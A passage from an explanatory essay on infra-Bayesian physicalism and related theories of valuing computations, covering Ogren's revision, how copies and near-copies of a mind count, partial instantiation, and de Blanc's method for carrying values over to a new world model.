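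It follows that destroying everything is the worst possible outcome, and that creating a separate world full of misery can't make things worse. For the toy machines, starting FLIPPED beside M can do no harm, although FLIPPED scores −2/3 per tick. Kosoy and Appel found this odd. They suggested that humans may not be perfect physicalists, that something may be wrong with the formalism, or that people should accept the principle. As a theory of value for minds, the original version has a serious defect, since nearly everyone thinks some lives are bad enough to be worth preventing.

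Ogren removes the restriction by starting from only the largest sets α that pass the test. In the blank screen example, only {0, 1} remains. The agent can now be certain that the program isn't running, and can prefer that it not run.

A drawback of the revision is that learning a mathematical fact can change an agent's conclusion about whether a program is running from a definite no to a definite yes. Suppose the world has only one possible physical state. An agent with no idea whether the program's answer is 1 or 2 concludes that the program isn't running, but an agent who knows that the answer is 1 concludes that it is, because {1} is the only set left. In the original theory, learning more could only narrow down the possibilities. Kosoy and Appel had predicted that a repair along these lines would lose this property and probably make learning harder.

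Ogren assumes that nobody can know that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something has computed it, which makes the result less strange for arithmetic. The result is harder to accept for minds, because someone who proved exactly what a mind would say under torture would have instantiated that answer, even without simulating the torture step by step.

### What the theory implies about copies

α records whether the world settles an answer, not how often, so a second run of M on the same inputs changes nothing. The theory gives no argument for Unification, but it treats exact copies as Unification does, because a loss function defined on γ and α can't depend on the number of runs.

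Kosoy thinks the number of runs isn't well defined. Two servers running the same AI in different rooms look like two copies of it, and moving them into the same room presumably makes no difference. But if a single computer calculates every byte twice to guard against errors caused by cosmic rays, it is hard to say whether it is running one copy or two. A computer with thicker wires raises the same question.

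Bostrom's test gives clear answers for most of Kosoy's series. The thick wires count as one run, and the servers count as two wherever they stand. The computer that checks itself is a borderline case, because its doubled calculations can differ briefly before they merge again. The series is therefore good evidence that the number of runs isn't always a whole number, which Bostrom already accepts, but weak evidence that there is no number of runs.

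Copies with different histories do count separately. If one copy of an agent wakes up in a red room and another in a green room, the agent's program is running on two different inputs, and a loss function can take both into account. Under the original theory, a selfish agent considered only its best-off copy. If the red room gave a loss of 2 and the green room a loss of 8, the agent's loss was 2. Ogren's revision allows many other rules, such as using the average loss (5) or the worst-off copy's loss (8).

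A theory can also count runs indirectly. Kosoy describes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. In this theory, the AI's goal is for the world to carry out computations that simulate a physical universe with many paperclips. A real universe with many paperclips would satisfy this goal equally well, because the theory makes no distinction between a thing and a simulation of it.

If a loss function can count paperclips inside a simulated universe, it could count brains in the same way. Under Ogren's revision, it could treat a universe with two brains in pain as worse than a universe with one. The revision can therefore accommodate Duplication within a universe if someone specifies which parts count as a brain in pain, but two runs of that entire universe would still count as one.

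### Two programs with three answers each

Γ has no measure of distance between programs, so near-variants of a program have the same status as unrelated programs. Suppose M and NUDGED both start in the content state and run for two ticks, reading the same two random numbers. Each program's answer is the number of ticks it spends in distress, which is 0, 1 or 2. Γ then has nine members, one for each pair of answers, with M's answer first. If the random numbers are 0.7 and 0.3, both machines stay in the content state, and the correct pair is (0, 0).

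| What happens | Pairs left in α |
|---|---|
| Nobody runs either program | all nine |
| M runs | (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, 2) |
| M runs, and NUDGED stops after one tick | (0, 0), (0, 1) |
| Both run | (0, 0) |

In the third case, NUDGED is still in content after the first tick, so it can no longer spend both ticks in distress. The world has ruled out the answer 2 but hasn't settled whether the answer is 0 or 1. Ogren calls a computation like this partly instantiated. Such a computation must have at least three possible answers, because ruling out one of two would leave only one.

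A loss function must assign a number to every combination of a correct pair and a set α that contains it. Even this tiny example has 2,304 such combinations. The theory doesn't require the numbers for M and NUDGED to be related, so a loss function that gives great value to one program and none to the other is as legitimate as any other.

Treating the two answers as independent also ignores the fact that NUDGED leaves content at every random number that would make M leave it. If NUDGED never leaves content, neither does M. An agent who knows this can rule out the pairs (1, 0) and (2, 0) in advance. If NUDGED runs alone and gives the answer 0, the only pair left is (0, 0), so M is instantiated even though nobody ran it. The reverse doesn't hold, because when M runs alone and gives the answer 0, NUDGED might still have left content at a number between 0.1 and 0.11.

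This is a problem for any loss function that adds up the values of all the instantiated programs, because a single run of NUDGED could count as two minds. If Γ also included a thousand versions of M's code with different variable names, and the agent knew they all gave the same answer, one run of M would count more than a thousand times. To avoid this, somebody has to decide which programs are the same, and the theory doesn't help with that decision.

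### Three places where degrees could enter

The most direct way to give near-copies intermediate weight is to write that weight into the loss function. In the example, M's two ticks in content are worth 2 points, and so are NUDGED's. A loss function could count both in full, for a total of 4, or multiply NUDGED's score by 0.072, its discounted bisimilarity distance from M, for a total of 2.144. The theory permits either, or any of the other discount rules, but it doesn't supply the distance, which brings its own problems. Under the original theory, such a rule couldn't give a miserable near-copy negative weight.

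Partial instantiation is already part of the theory, so it looks like a natural source of degrees, but it can be turned into a number in more than one way. When NUDGED stops after one tick, the world has ruled out one of NUDGED's two wrong answers, which suggests a weight of one half. Measured in bits, though, only about 37% of the answer has been settled, which suggests a weight of about 0.37.

The gap is very large for longer runs. Suppose a program's answer is the full list of words that M shows over a million ticks. The first 20 words rule out more than 99.9999% of the possible lists but settle only 20 of the million words, so the first method would count 20 ticks of M as almost the entire run. Ogren notes that someone can work out that an experience would be unpleasant without simulating it in full. If that knowledge ruled out most of the possible answers, the first method would likewise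 count a rough prediction of a mind's suffering as most of the suffering itself.

Whichever method we choose, partial instantiation measures how much of a program's answer the world determines, not how similar the program is to another. For example, half a run of FLIPPED is just as partial as half a run of NUDGED. Partial instantiation may help us value interrupted or unreliable runs, but we can't use it to work out how much value a complete run of a near-variant adds.

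The remaining option is to make Γ coarser by ignoring some differences between answers. Suppose Γ records only whether NUDGED spends both ticks in distress. Γ then has six members instead of nine, and the interrupted run fully determines NUDGED's answer, so the computation goes from partly to fully instantiated without passing through any intermediate degree.

Merging M and NUDGED into a single entry is harder because no single answer is right for both. On the random numbers 0.7 and 0.105, M stays in the content state while NUDGED moves to the distress state at the second tick. Merging every program with its nearest neighbours would run into the same problem as the chain from mergesort to insertion sort. A coarser Γ is a good way to ignore details that don't matter at all, such as variable names, but it only sorts programs into groups and doesn't measure how similar they are.

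### Carrying values over to a new model

Infra-Bayesian physicalism uses the same set of computations as the basis of value whatever physics turns out to be true. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) instead lets the basis change and translates the values to fit the new one. In one example, an agent has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model whose states don't include atoms, it no longer knows what its goal means.

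Altering a mind raises a similar problem. Somebody may know how good each state of the original is and need values for the states of the new version. De Blanc doesn't discuss minds, but his method applies to any two machines with a finite number of states and the same possible inputs and outputs:

1. For each machine, write down the probability of every move under every action, and what an observer would see in each state.
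2. Choose a map from new states to old ones. It can divide a state, for example by sending it half to one old state and half to another. Choose a second map in the opposite direction.
3. Translate a new state into the old model, use the old model to predict what happens next, and translate the prediction back. Compare the result with the new model's own prediction, then repeat the test in the other direction.
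4. Compare what an observer would see in each state with what the maps imply.
5. Add up all the errors, measured by KL divergence, and adjust both maps to make the total as small as possible.
6. Give each new state the average value of the old states that it maps to.

Steps 3 to 5 replace the exact matching of bisimulation with the best approximate match. De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can move left or right, can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to be at the right end. It then discovers that there are five positions. The best map found matches each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second position to the old second and the fourth to the old third. It divides the middle position almost equally between the old second and third. The right end keeps its value of 1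 and every other position gets 0, which is what most people would expect.

The divided state makes the method more flexible than a yes-or-no match. If the four old positions were worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new middle position would be worth about 1.5.

Applying the method to the toy machines, again as an illustration, gives mixed results. The original values are M's usual scores.

| Machine | Best match found | Average under carried-over values | Average by displayed word |
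|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | both content states map to M's content | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| NUDGED | each state maps to the state with the same word | 0.639 | 0.639 |
| FLIPPED | content maps to content; distress maps 78% to distress and 22% to content | about −0.3 | −2/3 |

SPLIT and NUDGED get exactly the right values, and a slight change in M's probabilities causes no jump. But FLIPPED seems less than half as bad as it is. Its distress state shows the same word as M's distress state but moves like M's content state, since both have a 90% chance of staying where they are. The best match is therefore a compromise between matching words and matching moves. The problem can grow with the number of actions a machine responds to, because each action adds errors about moves to the total but none about words.

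The method can also fail to give a unique answer. De Blanc wanted the match to depend only on structure, so the method can't choose between two matches that fit equally well. If both of M's states had a 50% chance of moving to the other and displayed nothing, swapping them would leave the total error unchanged but reverse their values. Even when a best match exists, a search may not find it. De Blanc's program started from random maps and made small improvements, and its runs settled on several different solutions. He reports the best of ten runs.

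He describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also assumes that both models use time steps of the same size, so it doesn't yet cover a translation of Shriya's file that takes five steps for each original one. Because it compares models rather than runs, it would give the states of an unused backup the same values as those of a living mind. Kosoy objects more generally to values that refer directly to physical states, because what people care about is large and complicated, and every new theory of physics would need its own complicated rules for finding it. Kosoy and Appel developed their theory largely to avoid such rules.
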